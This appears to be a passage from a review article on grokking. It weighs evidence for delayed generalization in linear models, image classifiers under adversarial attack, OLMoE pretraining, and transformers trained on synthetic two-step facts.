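| Gning and Dohmatob | Fits noise | Learns the core feature | Remaining training loss | Delay can still occur |

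Some of these explanations describe the same change. Kumar and colleagues identify Varma's memorizing circuit with the lazy solution and the generalizing circuit with the rich one, and they agree that the memorizing solution dominates early. Lyu's late solution, which fits the data with the smallest weights, is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by an efficient circuit. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas. In its analysis, training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift.

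The real conflict is over the role of small weights. Kumar and colleagues reject Varma's claim that efficiency, a preference for small weights, drives the transition, because in two of their tasks the generalizing solution had larger weights than the memorizing one. But they trained those networks with squared error and no weight decay, while Varma's theory concerns cross-entropy with weight decay. The counterexamples show that grokking doesn't require a preference for small weights, but that preference may still matter where weight decay is strong.

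Ungrokking, in which a network abandons features that already solve the task after some of its training data are removed, suggests that a preference for small weights is relevant. Late feature learning alone would make this hard to explain. A preference for the smallest weights that fit the data explains it, because fewer examples can be memorized with smaller weights. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as still unclear, even though the two go together in many experiments.

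The delay doesn't always require feature learning either, since it also occurs in Amir's model and ridge regression, which have fixed features. That doesn't refute Kumar's explanation of the tasks where fixed features would need far more data than the network has. In those tasks, learning the features is the slow part. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the switch from lazy to rich training may itself reflect a separation between fast and slow processes. Unequal speeds may therefore be the most general explanation, but researchers still have to find out what is slow in a given network and why.

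### A common cause without a common delay

The linear results show that linear regression can fit its data early and generalize much later, so neither the delay itself nor a cause that works equally well in linear regression is evidence of anything special to deep networks. Deep networks can still have slow processes of their own, such as developing a new circuit for modular addition, which a linear model with fixed features can't do. To show that such a process causes the delay in a particular network, researchers need evidence from inside the network or from interventions on its training, such as ungrokking.

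The cause of the delay is common, since most models learn some parts of a task faster than others, but the delay itself may not be. Suppose that in the two-direction example, new data varied as little in the second direction as the training data did. The test loss would then equal the training loss, 0.5*a*² + 0.00005*b*². Training would proceed exactly as before, with one direction ten thousand times slower than the other, but the test loss would be down to 0.00007 at *t* = 5 even though the slow direction was still unlearned.

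Unequal speeds therefore cause a long delay only if the slow part matters much more on new data than on the training data, and the quick part is not enough to do well on new data. Small training sets make this more likely, because by chance they can contain little information about a direction that is important elsewhere. Larger samples from the same source resemble new data more closely, which helps explain why adding data often shortens the delay. A deliberate difference between training and test data, like the uneven sampling in Carvalho and d'Avila Garcez's experiments, can lengthen the delay even when the dataset is large.

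## Does grokking occur in image classifiers trained in the usual way?

The boldest claim that grokking is general depends on a mismatch between training and test data, which can delay the rise in test accuracy. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) argue that grokking is common in practical image classification. They trained familiar kinds of network on standard image datasets, without enlarging the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose early, as usual, but accuracy on test images with small changes designed to cause errors rose much later, which they call delayed robustness.

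### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small to see. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a classifier on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 91.65% of the test images correctly, but only 0.02% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range.

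Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Humayun and colleagues also used. Instead of changing the weights to lower the loss, as training does, PGD changes the pixels to raise it, by repeating the step

*x* ← clip(*x* + *α* · sign(*g*))

Here *x* is the image, *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, and *α* is the step size. The sign of *g* shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The clip operation keeps each pixel within *ε* of its original value, so a larger *ε* allows a stronger attack.

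Humayun and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to *ε*, using six values from 0.03 to 0.20. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest limit is about 8/255 and the largest is a fifth of the whole range. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.0156 per step, and took 100 steps on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.156, so the attack could not reach the two largest limits on those datasets unless it started from a random point. The researchers generated new adversarial images throughout training because the changes that fool a network depend on its current weights.

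### Robustness after 10,000 steps

Their main example is ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier with connections that skip layers. They trained a narrow version on CIFAR10 with the Adam optimizer and no weight decay. Accuracy on adversarial images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it nearly matched accuracy on ordinary test images.

That run is long but not extreme. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed what they regard as standard practice and trained on CIFAR10 for 350 epochs in batches of 128, or about 137,000 steps.

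Humayun and colleagues saw the same late rise in several other settings:

- a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, on CIFAR10 and on the 100-class CIFAR100;
- ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from the large ImageNet collection;
- a four-layer MLP on 1,000 MNIST digits, with standard starting weights;
- a 12-layer GPT model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works.

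Text characters can't change by a small amount, so the Shakespeare experiment altered their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

Larger networks became robust sooner, as did networks trained with larger batches or more data. Giving training images random labels delayed the internal changes that accompany robustness, and the delay grew with the number of such images a network had to memorize.

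### Local complexity and region migration

Humayun and colleagues explain the late rise through the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit passes its value along when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible images into a huge number of regions and computes a linear function within each. Crossing a border between regions switches a unit on or off.

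Local complexity measures how many of these borders lie close to an image. Humayun and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Pick 25 perpendicular directions at random and move a short distance both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
2. Pass the points through the network.
3. In each layer, count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others.
4. Add up the counts for all the layers and average the totals over many images.

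The calculation uses no labels and no attack. In most of their runs, local complexity fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the borders moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. The team calls this region migration. Late in one MNIST run, two patches of input space near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, compared with about 32,000 and 33,000 in two patches of the same size farther away.

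Robustness rose during region migration. An image in the middle of a large region can change a little without switching any units on or off, so the output responds linearly. But a linear function can be steep enough for a small change to alter the answer, so large regions alone don't explain robustness. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, partly fill this gap. They replicated similar experiments and showed that local complexity limits how much a network's output varies over the data. Their limit applies to the average variation, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Humayun and colleagues say they don't yet know why the borders move away so late.

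### Ordinary test accuracy does not lag

The claim that grokking is widespread is about delayed accuracy on held-out data, but in these experiments with standard starting weights, accuracy on the ordinary held-out images was not delayed. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a Communications of the ACM news article for which Humayun gave an interview, notes that researchers had not observed grokking with the standard test sets of these image collections.

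Humayun and colleagues reply that whether a network appears to grok depends on the examples used to test it. When the ordinary test set shows no delay, they ask whether some other set would. That is reasonable, but the claim that networks "always grok" is much easier to defend if researchers may choose the test set, because most models learn some things slowly and a test that depends on one of those things will show a delay. Adversarial examples are a less arbitrary choice than most, since people want robust classifiers for practical reasons. But they differ from the held-out equations used in 2022, which came from the same table as the training equations. A network that becomes robust late has gained an additional ability after it had already generalized.

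Papyan and colleagues provide a more direct test of the prevalence claim. They trained three standard architectures on seven image collections and compared test accuracy when training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of the run. Some of their results were:

| Network and data | Test accuracy at zero training error | Test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 99.32% | 99.71% |
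| ResNet, CIFAR10 | 88.72% | 89.44% |
| DenseNet, STL10 | 67.79% | 70.81% |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 65.04% | 62.38% |

Training past zero error improved accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations and reduced it in three, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. These classifiers had learned nearly all they would learn about ordinary test images by the time they reached zero error.

Even deliberate attempts to induce grokking can fail. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) produced grokking in MLPs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, by multiplying the starting weights by eight. A convolutional network on MNIST did not grok at any weight decay they tried, even when they enlarged the starting weights of its fully connected layers eightfold. Enlarging the starting weights of all its layers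 made training unstable. A small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, did not grok either. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that convolutional networks extract useful features while they are still fitting the data, because they are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

Practical classifiers are also deeper than most networks in grokking experiments. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST and found that the deeper ones were more prone to grokking. With 5,000 training images, extra layers delayed the rise in both training and test accuracy. With 7,000, the four-layer network generalized without a clear delay, but in the deeper networks test accuracy rose with training accuracy and then rose sharply again after training accuracy had peaked.

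Fan and colleagues call this multi-stage generalization. The second rise coincided with a fall in the rank of the network's features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The total size of the weights was a poor predictor of when a network would generalize, since it shrank smoothly and almost identically in networks that generalized at different times. This is hard to reconcile with *Omnigrok*'s idea of a critical weight norm.

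A second rise in accuracy in a network that already works fairly well is closer to what a practitioner might encounter than a jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy. However, Fan and colleagues induced grokking by multiplying the starting weights by eight. Their results show that depth doesn't remove this kind of delay, but don't establish whether deep networks with standard starting weights ever have one.

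### Batch normalization removes the effect

The ResNet18 in the main experiment also lacked batch normalization, which recenters and rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch of examples. Humayun and colleagues write that almost all modern, high-performing networks use it, but they left it out of all their main experiments. When they added it to the convolutional network and ResNet18 on CIFAR10, delayed robustness either didn't occur or came much later.

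Their explanation is that batch normalization centers each unit's switching point on the data, which keeps the region borders close to the images. When they trained a ResNet18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and they saw no sign of region migration. This seriously weakens the claim that delayed robustness occurs in ordinary practice, because the usual ResNet18 includes batch normalization, which suppresses it.

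Some evidence on the other side comes from Papyan and colleagues, whose networks used batch normalization and still became harder to fool as training continued. Most of the improvement came after training error had reached zero. The team tested 100 images per network with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer. The change needed, relative to the size of the image, grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few networks improved a lot and most only slightly.

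Papyan and colleagues connect this improvement with neural collapse, in which the final features of all training images in a class converge on a single point. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) casts doubt on that connection, because one method of training robust networks produced no collapse.

Batch normalization may also hide a late gain in robustness by making networks more vulnerable in general. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) found that the technique lowered robustness to small adversarial changes by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets.

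The objection is also weaker for transformers, which normally use layer normalization rather than batch normalization. Layer normalization rescales the signals for each example independently of the rest of the batch. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept layer normalization in their transformers and still observed delayed robustness, though they followed the earlier work in removing batch normalization from ResNet18.

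### A weak attack can make a network look robust

PGD can fail to fool a classifier even when a tiny change to the image would. When a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, rounding can make the loss and its gradient zero, as in softmax collapse, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a CIFAR10 classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the classifier's answers.

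In the ResNet18 experiment, the scores had plenty of time to grow because training ran for 200,000 steps without weight decay. If this growth made PGD fail on more and more images, measured robustness would rise late and approach ordinary test accuracy, which is the pattern Humayun and colleagues report. The reported robustness is also surprisingly high. Lee and Chandrakasan's conventionally trained classifiers had almost no accuracy left at a limit of 4/255, about half the smallest limit Humayun and colleagues used.

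However, Lee and Chandrakasan also found that vanishing gradients distort PGD results only modestly in conventionally trained networks. Correcting for the distortion lowered accuracy under attack from 6.26% to 0.10% for one CIFAR10 network and from 7.94% to 4.10% for one trained on TinyImageNet. An error of a few percentage points could not explain the ResNet18 result unless much longer training made the distortion far worse. The fall in local complexity also does not depend on any attack.

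A stronger test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Humayun and colleagues included one AutoAttack experiment in their appendix. Robustness rose there too, but ordinary generalization was also delayed in that run.

All three of them later found a counterexample with Thomas Walker, reported in *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025). They trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR10 images for 36,000 steps, or 9,000 passes through the data. With weight decay alone, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 declined during training. It improved when they added a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Judging by the 2024 experiments, the small dataset and the weight decay may both have delayed robustness,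 so a longer run might have ended differently. But the result contradicts the word "always", at least for any training budget a practitioner would consider.

### Massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues repeated the main experiments with AutoAttack and extended them to vision transformers and to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Robustness rose late in the smaller networks, so the effect is not just a failure of PGD. But the changes they allowed were mostly tiny:

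| Network | Data | Largest change allowed (*ε*) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with shortcuts | MNIST | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | CIFAR10 | 0.0025 |
| ViT Small (vision transformer) | Imagenette | 0.0025 |
| GPT | Shakespeare | 0.01, in the embeddings |
| Pythia 160M | The Pile, a large text collection | 0.001, in the embeddings |

For ResNet18, the AutoAttack limit on pixel changes is a twelfth of the smallest limit in the 2024 experiments. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it is less than the gap between neighboring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The AutoAttack results therefore confirm that robustness to very small changes can develop late in training, but not that ResNet18 becomes nearly as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones at the limits Humayun and colleagues used.

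Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a cause for region migration. Some networks develop massive activations, a handful of internal values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A unit with weights *w* and bias *b* switches on or off where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, and the distance from an internal state *x* to that border is

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the list of weights. If one entry of *x* becomes huge, and the unit gives that entry enough weight, the distance becomes large too. Shortcuts carry the huge value from layer to layer, so it can move the state away from the borders throughout the network. The team proved that a large enough value guarantees this in a fully connected ReLU network with shortcuts. The proof doesn't cover attention or normalization layers, which transformers also contain.

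To test the idea, they set the largest activations to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number at random. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were right to begin with:

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
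| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity and lowered consistency in all three networks, while removing random ones changed little. This is good evidence that massive activations help keep the borders away, but weaker evidence that they make the networks robust, because removing them also severely reduced accuracy without any attack. A damaged network may be less sure of its answers and so easier to push from one to another.

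Even when intact, Pythia 160M was hardly robust: an attack limited to 0.001 changed more than 93% of its predictions. Robustness and region migration also appeared relatively early in its training, soon after ordinary accuracy leveled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect this is because the training set was much larger. If they are right, more data shortens the delay in robustness, as it does for grokking in modular arithmetic.

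### Is delayed robustness a form of grokking?

Two other observations suggest a link between delayed generalization and delayed adversarial robustness. When Humayun and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, region borders moved away from the data as the model grokked. In an MNIST network with enlarged starting weights, accuracy rose late on both ordinary and adversarial test images. The same geometric change can therefore accompany both delays.

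However, weight decay affects delayed robustness in image classifiers differently from delayed generalization in modular arithmetic, which suggests that the two delays have different causes. In modular arithmetic, stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay, up to a point. In Humayun and colleagues' summary of their MNIST experiments, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 made robustness arrive later, and on CIFAR10 different amounts either hastened or delayed region migration. Region migration may be common late in training but accompany different improvements in different networks.

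Delayed robustness therefore gives the mechanism claim some tentative support, but it isn't evidence for the prevalence claim, which requires late improvement on ordinary held-out data. It more strongly supports a separate claim, that a classifier can keep changing in important ways after its test accuracy levels off. Someone who watches only test accuracy would miss those changes, including the loss of robustness that Walker and colleagues found.

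## Does grokking occur in language model pretraining?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of which it sees only once. This leaves little room for grokking in the original sense. The training loss on a batch is computed before the model learns from it. If the text is new, the model can't have memorized it, so the training loss is nearly the same as the held-out loss, and the two can't stay apart for 100,000 steps.

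A gap could still exist for text the model saw earlier in the run. To find it, researchers would have to remeasure the loss on old batches and compare it with the loss on similar text the model had not yet seen. On Song and Ye's account, such a gap is unlikely when the dataset far exceeds the model's capacity.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report a form of grokking in an ordinary pretraining run.

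### Local grokking in OLMoE

They studied OLMoE, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). OLMoE is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion weights per token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024, *OLMoE*) trained it for 5.13 trillion tokens on a dataset of 4.06 trillion, so it saw about a quarter of the text twice and the rest once.

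Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and looked at mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. They report using 10,000 pretraining samples and 10,000 test samples in each domain. (The code benchmark has only 164 problems and the chemistry test about 100 questions, so the second figure can't refer to distinct questions there.) Their method was as follows:

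1. They called a pretraining sample memorized from the first checkpoint at which its average loss per token was below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, provided both remained true until the end. They set the threshold separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint.
2. They fine-tuned each checkpoint briefly so that it could follow instructions, and then tested it. A question counted as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model got it right more than 80% of the time, with at most one error.
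3. They grouped the samples by when the model memorized them and the questions by when it learned them. Within each domain, they then paired each training group with one test group, choosing the pairs whose texts were most similar overall.

They also discarded the 10% of test questions that the model seemed most likely to have met in training. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, gives the delays for four pairs in mathematics:

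| Training group memorized at step | Share of the dataset seen by then | Matched questions learned at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 0.5% | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | About an eighth | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | About a quarter | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | Over a third | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The second column, which the paper doesn't report, is calculated from the size of the dataset and the roughly 20 billion tokens that OLMoE processed every 5,000 steps.

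Li and colleagues call this pattern local grokking, in which the model reaches a stable low loss on one group of training text and learns to answer related questions much later. They state that global grokking, in which a model memorizes most of its data together and later improves on most test questions together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". Their claim has also narrowed since an earlier version, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), whose abstract reported grokking in "large-scale foundation models". Later versions refer to mixture-of-experts models.

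### Low loss on text the model has not seen

The word "memorized" is misleading here. Muennighoff and colleagues shuffled their data, so by step 5,000 the model had seen only about one in 200 of the mathematics samples. If its loss was low on a whole group of these samples, it must have predicted nearly all of them without having seen them. In any other grokking experiment, this would count as generalization. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such memorization "might be counted as 'generalization' in previous works", but argue that it still differs from the ability to solve new tasks.

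The losses weren't very low either. For chemistry, Li and colleagues tested thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a loss of 2.0 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of *e*^(−2), or about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A model reciting a passage from memory would have a loss close to zero, so the samples that fell below the threshold early were probably just easy to predict.

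Some of the samples may not have been in the training data. For the commonsense domain, Li and colleagues drew their pretraining samples from a collection of books in the Dolma dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues list OLMoE's sources as web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematics, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, but no general collection of books.

The method used here mixes samples the model has seen with samples it hasn't. A direct test would have compared the model's loss on samples before and after it saw them. A much lower loss on seen samples than on unseen ones from the same source would mean the model had memorized something, and researchers could then check whether the gap closed later.

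### A late rise built into the groups

The test groups have a different problem. Li and colleagues sorted questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then plotted accuracy for each group. Each group's accuracy therefore had to rise at the time used to define the group.

Suppose a model guessed at random on 10,000 four-choice questions at all ten checkpoints. About 110 of them would be placed in the group learned at step 855,000, because the model got them right at the last three checkpoints and wrong at the one before. Accuracy for this group would jump from zero to 100%, although the model had learned nothing. Lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics problems without answer options, but any question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong could enter a late group in a similar way.

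The pairing of training and test groups adds to the effect. Li and colleagues concentrated on training groups with an early date, since these leave more of the run to observe, so most test groups were bound to come later. Pairing the training groups at random with the ten test groups would give four positive delays about a quarter of the time. It would put the four test groups in the same order as their training groups only one time in 24, so the ordering is better evidence than the delays that the pairing is meaningful. But that evidence comes from four pairs in one domain, and the shortest delay is a single interval between checkpoints.

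The OLMoE evidence also comes from a single training run. In experiments with 12,000-parameter networks, Ootani found that repeating runs with different random seeds overturned three dramatic findings, each based on one run. He concludes that evidence for grokking should be a rate measured over many seeds. Few groups could afford that many runs of a model like OLMoE, but one run is still weak support for a general claim about pretraining.

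### A different kind of test

In the 2022 experiment, the training and held-out data came from the same task. Li and colleagues instead compare two tasks, predicting mathematical text and solving mathematical problems after fine-tuning. A model may become good at the first long before the second simply because the second is harder, even if the model never overfits.

They made the change because a held-out loss measures whether the model predicts the exact words of a text, while users care whether it gives a correct answer, which it could phrase in many ways. But a held-out loss would show whether the model had generalized to new text, and grokking was defined by comparing performance on training data with performance on new data.

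Muckatira and colleagues object to the missing held-out split and to the fine-tuning, because fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvement comes from pretraining alone. When Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the finished OLMoE model on a much larger set of instructions, including mathematics, its score on a test of school mathematics problems rose from 3.0% to 40.5%. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their checkpoints because the raw ones followed instructions too poorly to test, and they used a lighter method that changes only a small set of added weights. Even so, some of the late rise could reflect differences in how much each checkpoint gains from fine-tuning.

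### Expert pathways

For each sample, Li and colleagues also listed the experts with the most weight in each layer, adding experts until they accounted for 70% of the total weight. They call the resulting sequence the sample's pathway. To compare two samples, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pathway into the other. They also measured how similar the chosen experts were from one layer to the next.

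Early in training, most samples had nearly identical pathways. The pathways then diverged, but after a group reached low loss, its pathways became more alike again. Pathways also became smoother from layer to layer. Pairs of one mathematics sample and one code sample showed no steady trend, which suggests that the model was developing shared ways of processing related text. This is the most interesting result in the work, and it doesn't depend on whether the samples count as memorized.

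It is less clear that pathways can "monitor" generalization, as Li and colleagues propose. The correlations with test accuracy are very strong, from −0.93 to −0.98 for the distance between pathways and from 0.92 to 0.99 for their consistency across layers. The correlations for validation loss were much weaker, between −0.58 and 0.55. However, the calculation uses only checkpoints from after accuracy began its sustained rise. The rank correlations for mathematics, such as 0.9487, suggest that only four or five checkpoints were left. Over such a short stretch, anything that changes steadily in one direction, including the step number, will correlate almost perfectly with rising accuracy.

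Much of the routing also settles long before the late gains. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices matched the final ones after 5,000 steps. In another open family of models, *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports more than 70% agreement in most layers by the middle of training. The late changes therefore adjust a largely established pattern, though they could still matter.

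Li and colleagues support the link between simpler routing and generalization with a theorem that bounds the error of a one-layer mixture of experts. The bound is tighter when the routing is simpler. But the theorem assumes that the router never changes and that the experts stay close to their starting weights, as in lazy training. It can therefore be used to compare models with different fixed routers, but not to show that a change in routing during training makes a model generalize.

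They repeated the pathway measurements on nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model they trained on about 25 billion tokens. The pathways changed in the same way and correlated with accuracy without any fine-tuning. This partly answers the objection about fine-tuning and shows that the pathway result isn't unique to OLMoE. But they didn't repeat the comparison between training groups and matched test groups, which the claim of local grokking depends on.

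### A closer substitute for held-out data

Muckatira and colleagues tried to restore the missing split by dividing the sentence pairs in their grammar tests into two groups, according to whether the key phrase occurred in the training text. In three runs of a 60-million-parameter model, accuracy generally reached 80% on the pairs with phrases from the training text before it did on the others. Where they found a lag, it ranged from 100 to 900 steps. They then reassigned the pairs to the two groups at random 1,000 times. For five grammatical patterns, the random groups seldom produced a lag as long as the real one.

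For most of the patterns, the gap in log probability favoring the grammatical sentence widened over the same period that accuracy rose, so the lag isn't just an effect of the 80% threshold. The total training loss fell smoothly, with no visible change when each pattern improved.

However, those five patterns come from a benchmark of 67. Muckatira and colleagues dropped 19 because the model did well on them almost at once and 27 because it never reached 80%. Others didn't suit the method, and one that did suit it showed no lag. This is a sensible way to find cases worth examining, but it provides little evidence of how common a lag is.

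The random groups also don't rule out word frequency as a simpler explanation. Phrases that appear word for word in ordinary text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model learns common words first. Also, a phrase counted as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to get it right. Some of the "training" phrases were therefore new to the model when it first succeeded on them, much like the unread samples in OLMoE. The experiment is good evidence that a model handles familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that the model memorized the familiar ones and later replaced that memory with a rule.

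### Sudden learning without a gap

Some changes in pretraining are abrupt, which makes them easy to confuse with grokking. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated sequences. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head uses the word that followed the earlier "Captain" to raise the probability of "Okafor".

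*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a narrow window of training. The model's ability to use earlier text improves at the same time, and the change is large enough to appear as a bump in the training loss. This is unusual because the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, so even learning a skill like arithmetic would barely affect it.

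This is abrupt, like grokking, but lacks the delay. The model hadn't fitted its training data before the heads formed, and it improved on training text and new text at the same time.

The supply of data can affect whether the same learning process produces a gap between training and test performance. When every example is new, a two-layer transformer learning to predict repeated sequences improves abruptly on training and new data together. It groks if it is trained on only 512 sequences with weight decay. This supports the mechanism claim, since a process that causes grokking on a small dataset can also run in one-pass training. It also suggests that the prevalence claim fails in one-pass training because, with a constant supply of new text, the model has nothing to memorize before it generalizes.

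Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, argue that learning to copy does involve a delay. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 strings of random tokens followed by the beginning of one of them, which the model had to complete. Training loss leveled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. When the team halved or doubled the batch size, basic copying still took about 38,000 updates, even though the models had seen different amounts of text by then.

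Lv and colleagues accept that a model may still be learning to copy after its training loss levels off, so they also measured how much earlier context improved the model's text predictions. This benefit stopped growing after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the model could copy random strings. There was thus a real delay between two uses of a similar skill. But random strings look nothing like the training text, so the model was late in extending the skill to unfamiliar input, as with the delayed robustness of image classifiers and Pythia, rather than late in succeeding on held-out text of the same kind.

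Some abilities develop much later still. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) traces two sets of attention heads through the training of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model without separate experts. Heads that promoted copying an answer from the prompt had their greatest effect after 9 billion tokens. Heads that promoted the correct answer had almost no effect until 336 billion tokens and a strong effect only after 2.5 trillion. This is good evidence that important changes continue late into an ordinary training run. A slowly learned skill replaced a quickly learned one, which resembles competition between circuits, but the earlier skill was a general habit of copying rather than memorization of particular training examples.

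### What a large training run would need

For grokking to occur in the training of a leading model, some data would have to recur often enough for the model to fit it closely before learning the rule behind it. New examples of the same kind would have to remain difficult. Training would then have to continue, with weight decay or some remaining loss still pushing the model toward the rule. In one-pass training, most text does not recur often enough for the model to fit it closely. Even OLMoE's most repeated documents appeared only twice, not counting any duplicates in the data.

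Large datasets contain repeated material, and developers sometimes repeat good sources on purpose. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports a case in which repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens. The model performed like one with about 13% fewer parameters on general test loss, but like one with half as many on a measure of how well its attention heads found earlier matches in the text. Repetition can therefore damage the heads that let a model continue new sequences. This resembles the first half of grokking, in which a model fits particular examples at the expense of a general skill, but grokking also requires the skill to recover with further training.

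Nobody has yet shown this whole sequence in a large pretraining run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, notes that current studies have not shown that the quantitative findings from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining. It describes other cases in which internal changes came before visible gains. In one, attention patterns that track grammar formed during a sharp drop in loss, before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving for a time. Both fit a broad version of the mechanism claim, but neither involves a model that had already fitted its training data.

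## Does grokking occur when language models train repeatedly on small datasets?

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained language model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. They may go through the same examples many times. If the examples also follow a rule that the model could learn, delayed generalization is more likely during fine-tuning than during one-pass pretraining.

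The clearest evidence of grokking comes from a slightly different setting, in which small transformers built like language models are trained from scratch on made-up facts or sentences.

### Combining two facts

A model that has learned "Ada's sister is Ruth" and "Ruth was born in Leeds" should be able to complete "Ada's sister was born in" without writing out the step in between. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether transformers can learn to do this. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. They then trained an eight-layer transformer, with weight decay of 0.1, on all 40,000 of these facts and about 274,000 two-step facts that follow from them.

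The network fitted more than 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on held-out two-step facts had never exceeded 9.2%, but it kept improving until it was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. With batches of 512, the network needed roughly 23 passes through the data to fit it and more than 1,100 to generalize. This is grokking in the original sense, because the held-out facts were a random sample of the same kind as the training facts.

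The delay depended on the number of two-step facts per single fact in the training data. The delay was long at a ratio of 7.2, but at 18 the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new two-step facts before it had finished fitting its training data. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities but kept the ratio fixed, the gap in epochs between the training and test curves hardly changed. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size.

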